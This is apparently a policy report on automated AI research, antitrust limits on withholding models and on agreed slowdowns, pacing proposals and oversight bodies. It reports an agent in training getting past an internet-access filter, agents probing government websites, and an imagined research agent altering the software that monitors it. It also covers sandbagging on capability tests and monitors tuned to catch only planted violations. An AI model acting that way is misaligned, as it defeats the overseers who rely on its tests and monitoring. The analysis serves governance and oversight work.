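Comparing the operator's records with the company's could expose false labels. Suppose an operator reports that a company used 72 million chip-hours in a month, the equivalent of 100,000 chips running continuously. The company says it used 50 million of them to serve customers, but its records of paid and free use show an amount of text that should have taken about 30 million. An auditor would ask what the other 20 million were for. The company might have kept chips idle for busy periods, or it might have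 counted research agents as customers. It could also exaggerate how much computing each answer requires, so the auditor would have to test that figure on the company's equipment.

This check works best when the operator is independent of the AI company. Google runs much of its AI on its own chips in its own buildings, so it would be reporting on itself, and an outside inspector would need access to the meters as well as the accounts.

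## Competition between AI companies

A frontier company's newest model is now one of its best research tools, and the company can choose whether anyone else may use it. If it keeps the model to itself, its lead could grow for as long as rivals have to work with weaker models, even if those rivals have just as many chips. Competition law might limit such a lead, but it may also stop rivals from agreeing to slow down.

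### How a lead could grow

Suppose companies A and B start level. A builds a model that doubles the speed of its research but doesn't release it. B uses the best publicly available model, which makes its research one and a half times as fast. After a year, A has made 24 months of progress at the original pace and B has made 18, so A is six months ahead. A then builds a model that makes its research three times as fast as it was originally, while the best public model makes B's only twice as fast. By the end of the second year, A's lead is 18 months. A's customers have fallen behind A too, because they also use the public model.

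A leading AI company has a good reason not to sell access to its best model, since a competitor would buy it and catch up. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5. Toner and colleagues expect that companies may wait longer to release their best models as research automation matters more to their competitive position. This would go against what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that society has time to adjust.

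Outsiders can't tell how wide the gap is between AI companies' internal and public models, because no rule requires companies to report it consistently. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that research automation will happen almost entirely out of public view, and that most of the public may not notice the early acceleration.

IFP lists economic power, cyber operations and persuasion as areas in which a company with a large lead could gain an advantage. The company might also stop selling its best model to software or drug developers and compete with them instead. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while "no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". IFP calls these risks speculative, and they depend on the lead lasting.

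There may also be fewer independent competitors than it appears. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Microsoft would therefore share in OpenAI's gains, but that would spread power only among a few very large companies.

### What could keep rivals close

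A withheld model brings in no revenue from customers, and research is expensive. A company that withholds its best model loses business if a rival sells something nearly as good. The pressure to release is strongest when rivals' models are close in capability. A company with a long lead can sell its second-best model, still offer a better product than its rivals, and keep its best model for research.

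Knowledge spreads between AI companies when employees change jobs, and California generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar them from joining a competitor. Automation could slow this spread, because a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who know how its methods work, and AI agents don't leave for another employer. Strict compartmentalisation would slow it further.

A leading company's rivals can copy its published ideas, or save effort by knowing that a problem has a solution. Most importantly, they can automate their own research. If two companies working at the same pace both doubled it in the same year, the leader's lead would not grow. The outcome depends heavily on whether several companies automate at about the same time. The frontier companies all use AI agents in research already, so one company pulling far ahead is a possibility worth preparing for, but not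 the obvious result.

### What a four-month lag would mean

Open-weight models are the followers whose progress outsiders can best measure. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the capabilities of open-weight models trailed those of the best closed models by about four months.

If the lag stays at four months while the frontier moves twice as fast as before, the gap equals eight months of progress at the old pace. If the frontier moves ten times as fast, the gap equals 40 months.

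This calculation assumes that every advance still reaches open-weight models four months later, which is fairly optimistic because open-weight developers would have to speed up to the frontier's new pace. The table compares this case with two others, all starting from a four-month lag.

| What the followers do | Gap if the frontier moves twice as fast | Gap if it moves ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
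| Stay four months behind | 8 months of old-pace progress | 40 months |
| Continue at the old pace | 16 months after one year | 112 months after one year |
| Speed up equally and at once | 4 months, with a delay of 2 months | 4 months, with a delay of 12 days |

If the companies behind the leader speed up as much as it does and at the same time, the gap in ability doesn't grow, and they reach each new level sooner. This might happen if good research agents are widely available. If the best agents stay inside one company, the outcome would be closer to the case where the other companies continue at their old pace.

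The starting figure is uncertain too. IFP's estimate of eight months for China's lag also covers open-weight models, and it would double the gaps in the table's first row. Both estimates depend on what the leading companies release. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it four months after that, the real lag is seven months. If progress is twice as fast as before, those seven months are worth 14 months at the old pace. The company could withhold its models for longer without changing the published lag.

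### Policies that rely on close followers

Some governments and researchers treat open-weight models as a fair guide to the frontier. Academics can study these models' weights directly, which they can't do with closed models. But if open-weight models trailed the frontier by 40 months, using them to understand the best models of mid-2026 would be roughly like studying GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Competition authorities that count on free models to restrain prices and market power would also be relying on models that far behind.

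The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its defences. If the frontier moved ten times faster and followers sped up equally, the lag would be 12 days. That would be good for competition but would leave hospitals and power companies almost no time to fix their software.

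The case for restricting closed models would be stronger if unrestricted equivalents took longer to appear. An objection to such restrictions is that equivalents appear soon, and IFP accepts that the restrictions reduce risk only temporarily. They would achieve much more if equivalents took two years to appear.

Governments could review these policies whenever the gap passed a set size, if companies reported on their internal models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* suggests that private verification bodies under federal oversight could report on competition within the industry. It also warns that the cost of working with these bodies could keep new companies out, and that the bodies might join the industry in lobbying for rules that discourage newcomers.

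### Distillation as a way to catch up

A developer can narrow a competitor's lead through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the competitor's stronger one. For example, the stronger model may have learned to solve difficult mathematics problems through a huge number of attempts, which used a lot of computing power. The developer's model can learn from the finished solutions and skip most of those attempts. IFP argues that this is how Chinese companies benefit from expensive American training. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) quotes a White House accusation that China runs "industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind.

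Distillation works only on models that the copier can query, so it helps followers keep up with the best public models but not with models that a company keeps internal. The risk of being copied gives the leading company another reason to withhold its best models.

When a campaign to copy AI models is spread over several providers, each company may see only part of it. IFP wants companies to share information about such campaigns, and recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with companies on minimum safeguards. Just Security argues that uncertainty about competition law discourages companies from acting together. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would protect companies that exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce listed AI security risks, which include distillation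 by hostile states.

The protection for sharing information does not cover boycotts, so companies could warn each other about a suspicious customer, but agreeing not to serve that customer might still be illegal. Strong measures against distillation could hurt small developers and academics who train on larger models' outputs for ordinary reasons. Measures aimed at large, covert campaigns would harm competition less than a general ban.

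### Could competition law reach a withheld model?

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits a company from monopolising a market, but it doesn't prohibit success through a better product. American courts are also reluctant to make companies share their advantages. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. A company is more exposed to liability if it stops supplying a rival after years of profitable cooperation, as in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access is a little closer to that situation than withholding a model it had never sold to anyone would be.

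To make an AI company release an internal model under competition law, a government would have to define the market, show that the company had monopoly power in it, and show that withholding the model unlawfully excluded competitors. This would be hard while several companies sell comparable models. There is no known case of a court or competition authority trying to force such a release.

Even a successful antitrust case might come too late. A federal court found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, but it did not decide on remedies until September 2026 (The Legal 500, *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026). In those 17 months, an AI company working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it previously made in nearly three years. The judge declined to break up Google's advertising business and imposed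 rules on its conduct instead.

From 2027, California's new ban on monopolisation will provide a separate basis for cases, and the European Commission has adopted guidance on when dominant companies break the law by excluding competitors. Neither is known to have been applied to a withheld AI model.

Selective release may be easier to challenge than complete secrecy because outsiders can see who has access. Anthropic gave members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that searches critical infrastructure for security flaws, exclusive access to Mythos Preview. AI Central reports that an analysis in ProMarket argued this could breach the Sherman Act's rules on agreements. The argument is far from conclusive, since the consortium has a real security purpose.

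The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, is also investigating AI companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and Axios described it as a probe over AI safety. As far as is publicly known, the FTC has not said whether the inquiry also covers competition, so the inquiry is not evidence of a case about companies withholding models or agreeing to slow down.

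### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Any AI company may slow its own research, but agreeing with competitors to slow down together creates legal risk. US courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The law firm finds that existing statutes, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. Congress wrote that act for joint research, so it is poorly suited to agreements to slow research down.

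In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

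Competition officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also saw no need for an exemption.

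Some competitors and critics suspect that the companies are protecting themselves. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules under a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve the companies' ranking from when it began.

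In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department explained that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but this reassurance covers less than AI companies want. An AI company could probably use the same reasoning to warn a rival that a certain attack defeats its safeguards. An agreement to postpone the next training run by six months, however, directly affects what the companies will sell and when, and Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle that case.

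Companies have little other guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained that they had not replaced them. The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026, but AI Central found after the comment period closed that they had issued none. The Justice Department has since considered guidance on AI safety, but according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), lawyers were still debating in mid-November whether existing law was clear enough.

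New guidelines could adopt a proposal in Lawfare that the antitrust agencies commit to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. One group has suggested a safe harbour for research partners whose combined market share is below 25%. The safe harbour might help small companies, but the combined share of the leading AI developers would probably exceed the limit, and a slowdown without them would achieve little.

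A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. There is no known letter about a research slowdown. A letter wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, who can sue under the same law. The Legal 500 reports that a lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. The accusation is unproven, but it shows that some legal risk would remain even with officials' support.

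### What the Senate bill would allow

The Schiff-Banks bill would go further than guidance by exempting agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed security risks. The list includes AI that improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human oversight.

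Suppose three companies wanted to stop their agents, for six months, from launching large training runs. They would first have to describe the risk and the restriction in writing to the Justice Department. They wouldn't need its approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court to block the plan if it was likely to increase overall risk, for example by helping a reckless competitor take the lead.

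If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. That could be difficult if the delay also saved each company billions of dollars in computing costs. IFP adds that the companies might be able to raise this defence only after long and expensive litigation, so it wants courts to dismiss protected cases promptly.

The bill also has gaps from the public's point of view. The notices would stay secret, so a smaller competitor might not learn about an agreement that affected it. The agreements would not need an end date. The explicit exclusion of price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies to the exchange of information but not to agreements on delay. Congress could extend the exclusion to agreements on delay, limit each agreement to a fixed period, and require a public summary.

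AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only one action on the bill, its introduction on 23 July. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* contains a similar proposal from Representative Latta.

Legal permission to coordinate might not be enough. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, finds that rival companies can slow down together if they have enough trust and transparency (summarised in Import AI, 2026). An exemption would let companies promise to slow down, but each would still need to know that the others were keeping the promise.

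### Making companies share their internal models

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, a company that starts using a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data on laboratory science. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model too. If it had to share the coding model, DeepMind could combine it with its own data and probably build the better science model. Being first to automate research would then be a much smaller advantage, so companies might spend less on trying to be first. Rivals could also find dangerous behaviour that the developer had missed.

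The proposal to share models between companies would probably reduce concentration more reliably than it would slow research. Sharing a model that doubles the pace of research would speed up every company that had been behind. Companies might eventually invest less in better research agents, but they would still have a motive to improve coding models, which also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers. Companies with the most chips would gain the most from a shared model.

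Enforcement would be difficult too. A company could offer rivals a weaker version, charge a prohibitively high price, or argue that its newest model was still being tested and not yet in use. A regulator would need to inspect the company's systems to compare the version it uses with the one it offers rivals. That is probably simpler than monitoring every experiment, but it still requires technical staff and access that governments mostly lack.

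The biggest drawback of requiring wider access to companies' internal models is security. Thousands more people could try to misuse or distil the models, and some internal versions lack the safeguards that customers' versions have. Sharing models only with vetted outside evaluators would be much safer and would keep most of the benefit for safety testing, but it would not reduce the incentive to race. A compromise would be to require wider access only when the gap between a company's internal and public models is very large and the internal model has passed security tests.

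## Limits on the pace of automated research

Even if the law let AI companies slow down together, they would still have to decide what to slow. People have used "pacing" for anything from a two-week wait to a halt in training. The proposals measure different things, and a company could evade some much more easily than others.

### What the employees and Amodei asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

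The signatories argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated research. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

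In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

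He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models show these faults, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

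OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, however, that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is almost the opposite of pacing, since research would continue while the gap between internal and public models widened.

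### What the companies have done since

OpenAI paused training in response to incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped trial-and-error training for two weeks on models intended for release, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this later pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

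Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer. In November, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's mocking account of Amodei's plans, reports that he said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic also delayed its own use of one frontier model, moved staff to safety and security work, and planned to move 100 more.

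Even so, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that same month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

These pauses show that a company can stop training quickly when it wants to, but whether they slowed research by much is unclear, because nobody outside the companies has published a measurement of their effect. Staff can continue small experiments while a large run waits, and OpenAI's researchers have already shown that they will move freed computing power to other models.

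### A cap on capability gains

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. For example, a law could let a company's best model gain at most eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every six months. Auditors would test all of the company's models, including unreleased ones. If a new model scored ten points above the previous best, the company would have to set it aside until the next period.

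The company would learn the score only after training the model. A cap would therefore mostly restrict the use of models that already exist, and someone could still steal them. A company near the limit would also have good reason to dispute the auditors' method of analysis, because METR's results for Anthropic varied widely depending on the method used.

A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of designs from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that auditors could detect this by training the model further on research tasks to bring out hidden ability. They could also use AI systems to search the company's records for signs of sandbagging.

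A simple cap lets the company decide how to use the resources it can't put into a stronger model. It could prepare data and test ideas, then catch up as soon as the next period began. The AI Futures Project would therefore use capability scores mainly to adjust other limits.

### A waiting period before new models do research

A government could instead require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, has said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

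The table shows how much longer each generation of models would take if a company made no progress during the wait. In practice, the company could keep working with older models, so these figures are upper limits.

| Time needed to build the next model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 4 times | 10 times |
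| 7 days | 3 times | 14 times | 40 times |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference while a new generation of models takes six months, but it would matter much more if automation cut that to a week. This is the design's main attraction, because people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen can accept a rule that would have little effect if they are right. A nine-month wait could also mean that the public gets a model before the company's own research agents do, which would reverse the usual order.

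An auditor would have to check which model did each piece of research. Anthropic exempts safety work, so staff could label a capability project as safety work. They could also improve an old model in many small steps and claim that no step produced a new model. The rule doesn't free chips for other purposes, but the company can sell access to the new model or use it for safety research while it waits.

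### Safety conditions for continuing

Some proposals would let research move at any speed if the company met certain conditions. Chan and colleagues give robust monitoring of automated research as an example of such a condition. A regulator might plant 100 forbidden actions among an agent's ordinary work and require the company's monitoring software to catch at least 99 before agents could run larger experiments.

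*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme from the research group GovAI, applies the same idea to tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause, then resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The pause could be voluntary, part of an agreement between developers, or a legal duty. In another version, one auditor would test the models of several developers that had agreed to pause after a failure.

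The AI Futures Project would eventually replace separate conditions with an overall limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming period causes an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. The government would then set a maximum, for example 1% a month. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group accepts such a high limit because it guesses that a race at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

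Nobody can currently measure this kind of risk to within a percentage point. METR and Anthropic couldn't agree even on an early warning threshold, and METR's reports don't put a number on the risk. Whether a company met a 1% limit would therefore depend heavily on who assessed it. Companies would pressure the assessors, and might tune their monitoring to catch planted violations while missing real ones.

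Conditions have an advantage over a cap because a company can resume faster research by meeting them. This would give it a direct reason to use idle staff and chips to fix whatever had failed.

### How the IFP scheme would work

IFP calls "pacing" vague and would limit it to cases where a company crosses one of IFP's if-then thresholds. Officials would then encourage the company to move computing power and staff from the risky research to doing safety research, strengthening society's defences, or making existing models more widely used.

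Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers, 50,000 to research capabilities and 10,000 to research safety. Also suppose federal guidelines set a threshold that is crossed when agents launch most large experiments without a person's approval and the monitoring software misses more than 5% of planted violations.

In March, agents launch 60% of the large experiments themselves, and the software misses eight violations. A Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employee stationed at the company reports both figures. IFP wants CAISI to have such staff and a direct line to a senior official who could respond.

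The official and the company agree to move 30,000 chips out of capability research. The company uses 20,000 of them to serve customers, which brings in revenue. The other 10,000 go to improving the monitoring software, with a government subsidy. Some engineers move to that project, while others help hospitals use the current model. The company still uses its remaining 20,000 chips for capability research, but a person now approves every large experiment. By June the software misses only two violations in 100, and the company begins to move chips back.

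The company could cheat by passing off research as serving customers, for instance by paying a customer to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project, which proposes fixed shares of computing power, would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. It would also make them publish the code and results from the share set aside for safety research. A company that hid capability research there would give its discoveries to competitors. But safety researchers might then avoid working with the company's most advanced code, because publishing their work would leak it. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and allow some exceptions.

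Its full version reserves 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. In the example, capability research would fall from 50,000 chips to 5,000, a much deeper cut than the official negotiated.

The main weakness of IFP's scheme is that crossing a threshold doesn't automatically trigger any action. Officials would consider moving resources, but IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit in advance to particular guidelines. If a company refused to cooperate, officials would try to persuade it and offer it a subsidy. IFP prefers this flexibility because nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be, but it also means the scheme would work best for companies that already wanted to slow down.

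### Objections to pacing

Slower research could delay medical and economic benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to many deaths. IFP replies that limits on the riskiest research need not slow innovation overall, because the freed chips and staff could go toward developing applications such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That reply is convincing for benefits that today's models can provide, but not for cures that depend on models nobody has built yet.

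A careful company could also fall behind less careful ones. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A law covering every American developer would solve this problem within the United States but not abroad. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. A domestic slowdown could therefore provide about a year of extra time, and a longer one would need an international agreement that each side could verify.

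The vagueness that IFP complains about makes it easy to support pacing without giving anything up. Executives can endorse it, still release new models every month, and truthfully say they never promised to stop. The reply is that a broad phrase brought together people who disagreed about details, and that more specific designs followed. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more specific than his first. Besides the waiting period, he wants laws to require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also wants laws to make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

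Some critics want stricter limits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except one it favoured. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam similarly complained that Amodei's plan does far more to control AI than the officials who would regulate it. The AI Futures Project replies that fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse than risk assessments, because they apply equally to every company and a breach is easier to prove. Officials could still choose whom to investigate, and they have already restricted individual companies' models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several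 weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of favouritism is a good reason to prefer simple limits at first, even if a well-run system of risk assessments would be better in theory.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in November that many people fear the wrong kind of self-improvement. He wrote in a personal capacity, but any limits would apply to his employer.

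Ball uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is an important input into better versions of itself. For example, metalworkers used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the material for new track. Under strong recursion, a technology would plan and build its successor on its own, which as far as he knows has never happened. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR's finding about Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified them. He adds that companies have hugely increased the computing power they use to run AI for engineering and research, which METR's comparison with training compute doesn't capture.

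He supports laws that keep people in real control of AI development, as well as embedded evaluators, incident reports and safety audits. But he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. The skills that make a model dangerous in biology could also lead to new medicines, and companies need capable AI to monitor their agents and study alignment.

The distinction is useful because it separates a loss of human control from an increase in speed. It also shows that Ball and Amodei disagree less than it might seem, since Amodei wants to slow the loop and keep people in it, and his waiting period exempts safety work. But Ball accepts that weak recursion alone could bring faster progress than anyone has seen, and significantly greater risks, within about a year. Legislatures and hospitals would have the same trouble keeping up whether or not a person had specified the tasks. Companies also hand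 over research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which weak recursion becomes strong, and a law that applied only to strong recursion could easily come too late.

### When limits could start

President Trump opposes a slowdown. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News reported later that month that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill. Trump could veto such a bill.

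The AI Futures Project would start strictly limiting the pace of research once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile today. They agree on starting a moderate trial now, ideally one in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so strict limits might be needed while he can still block them. The group thinks state governments or agreements between companies might be enough to enforce some of its proposals.

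## Oversight bodies and their powers

Any limit on automated research needs someone outside the company to judge whether the company is keeping to it. That overseer needs access to the company's data and staff, the expertise to interpret what it learns, the authority to order changes, and the ability to act in time. Existing overseers usually lack at least one of these. METR had unusual access and expertise at Anthropic but couldn't order changes. The European Commission can impose large fines, but its strongest powers apply to models on the market.

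### What the existing bodies can do

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, is part of the Commerce Department. It can't require developers to hand over a model or stop a company from using one, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside Britain's technology ministry, also lacks these powers and depends on voluntary agreements. In 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year, roughly what the Institute for Progress (IFP) now wants for CAISI.

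The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand documents, test a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. But a company can't withdraw a model it never put on the market, so for a purely internal research model, the Commission would have to rely on information requests and fines, and would first have to establish that the Act applies. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also work on many other parts of AI policy.

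California and New York require developers to submit reports but have no independent way to check them. IFP adds that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack on Hugging Face.

| Overseer | Access | Expertise | Authority over research | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | What companies volunteer | Government testers | None | Depends on when companies share models |
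| UK AI Security Institute | What companies volunteer | Government researchers | None | Depends on when companies share models |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models | Own staff and appointed experts | Fines, limits on sale | Formal procedures |
| California and New York | Reports that companies write | Little independent checking | Penalties for breaking the reporting rules | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within days |
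| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Specialists in measuring AI progress | None | 11 weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's, as pledged | Depends on whom the companies admit | None announced | Continuous, if the access is |

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside team can learn under a voluntary agreement. The team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

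Anthropic showed METR how its training methods had become more efficient over the years, how much it spent on running AI agents, and which staff had contributed to which advances. It also shared internal documents on research that AI had done by itself. The two employees who worked most closely with METR were, in METR's view, the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They met the METR team often, collected data and did some of the analysis.

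Anthropic's help made up for METR's lack of inside knowledge, but it meant that the company being assessed prepared part of the evidence. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore had to trust many of the records it received.

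### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. According to thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR saw. METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

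METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot project that companies could leave at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers would not have known that a company had left, even if it did so because it disliked where the work was heading. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. The terms were still an improvement on some earlier agreements because they gave companies no right to approve the final report.

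Even with heavy redactions, access can make a company's public statements more accurate. Brinsa reports that after reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR suggested it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up from AI as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold. Readers of only the public report would have had no reason to question the wording.

### Why access isn't enough

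In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR could publish this judgement, but it couldn't require a better argument before Anthropic kept using the models. It had no more power in November, when it judged that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold.

Suppose an evaluator stationed at a company discovers that research agents are altering the software that monitors them. Under a voluntary agreement, she can warn the staff and perhaps the board, but the company decides whether to stop the agents, how much of her report to publish and whether to invite her back. It would probably stop the agents if it worried about its reputation, but it might delay if it were two weeks from finishing its most important training run.

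According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators the company has pledged to admit, so METR's redaction terms may not apply to those evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI could improve on those terms by letting evaluators send an unredacted report to a government agency. A law would have to guarantee that option to stop the companies from later withdrawing it.

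### Resident nuclear inspectors

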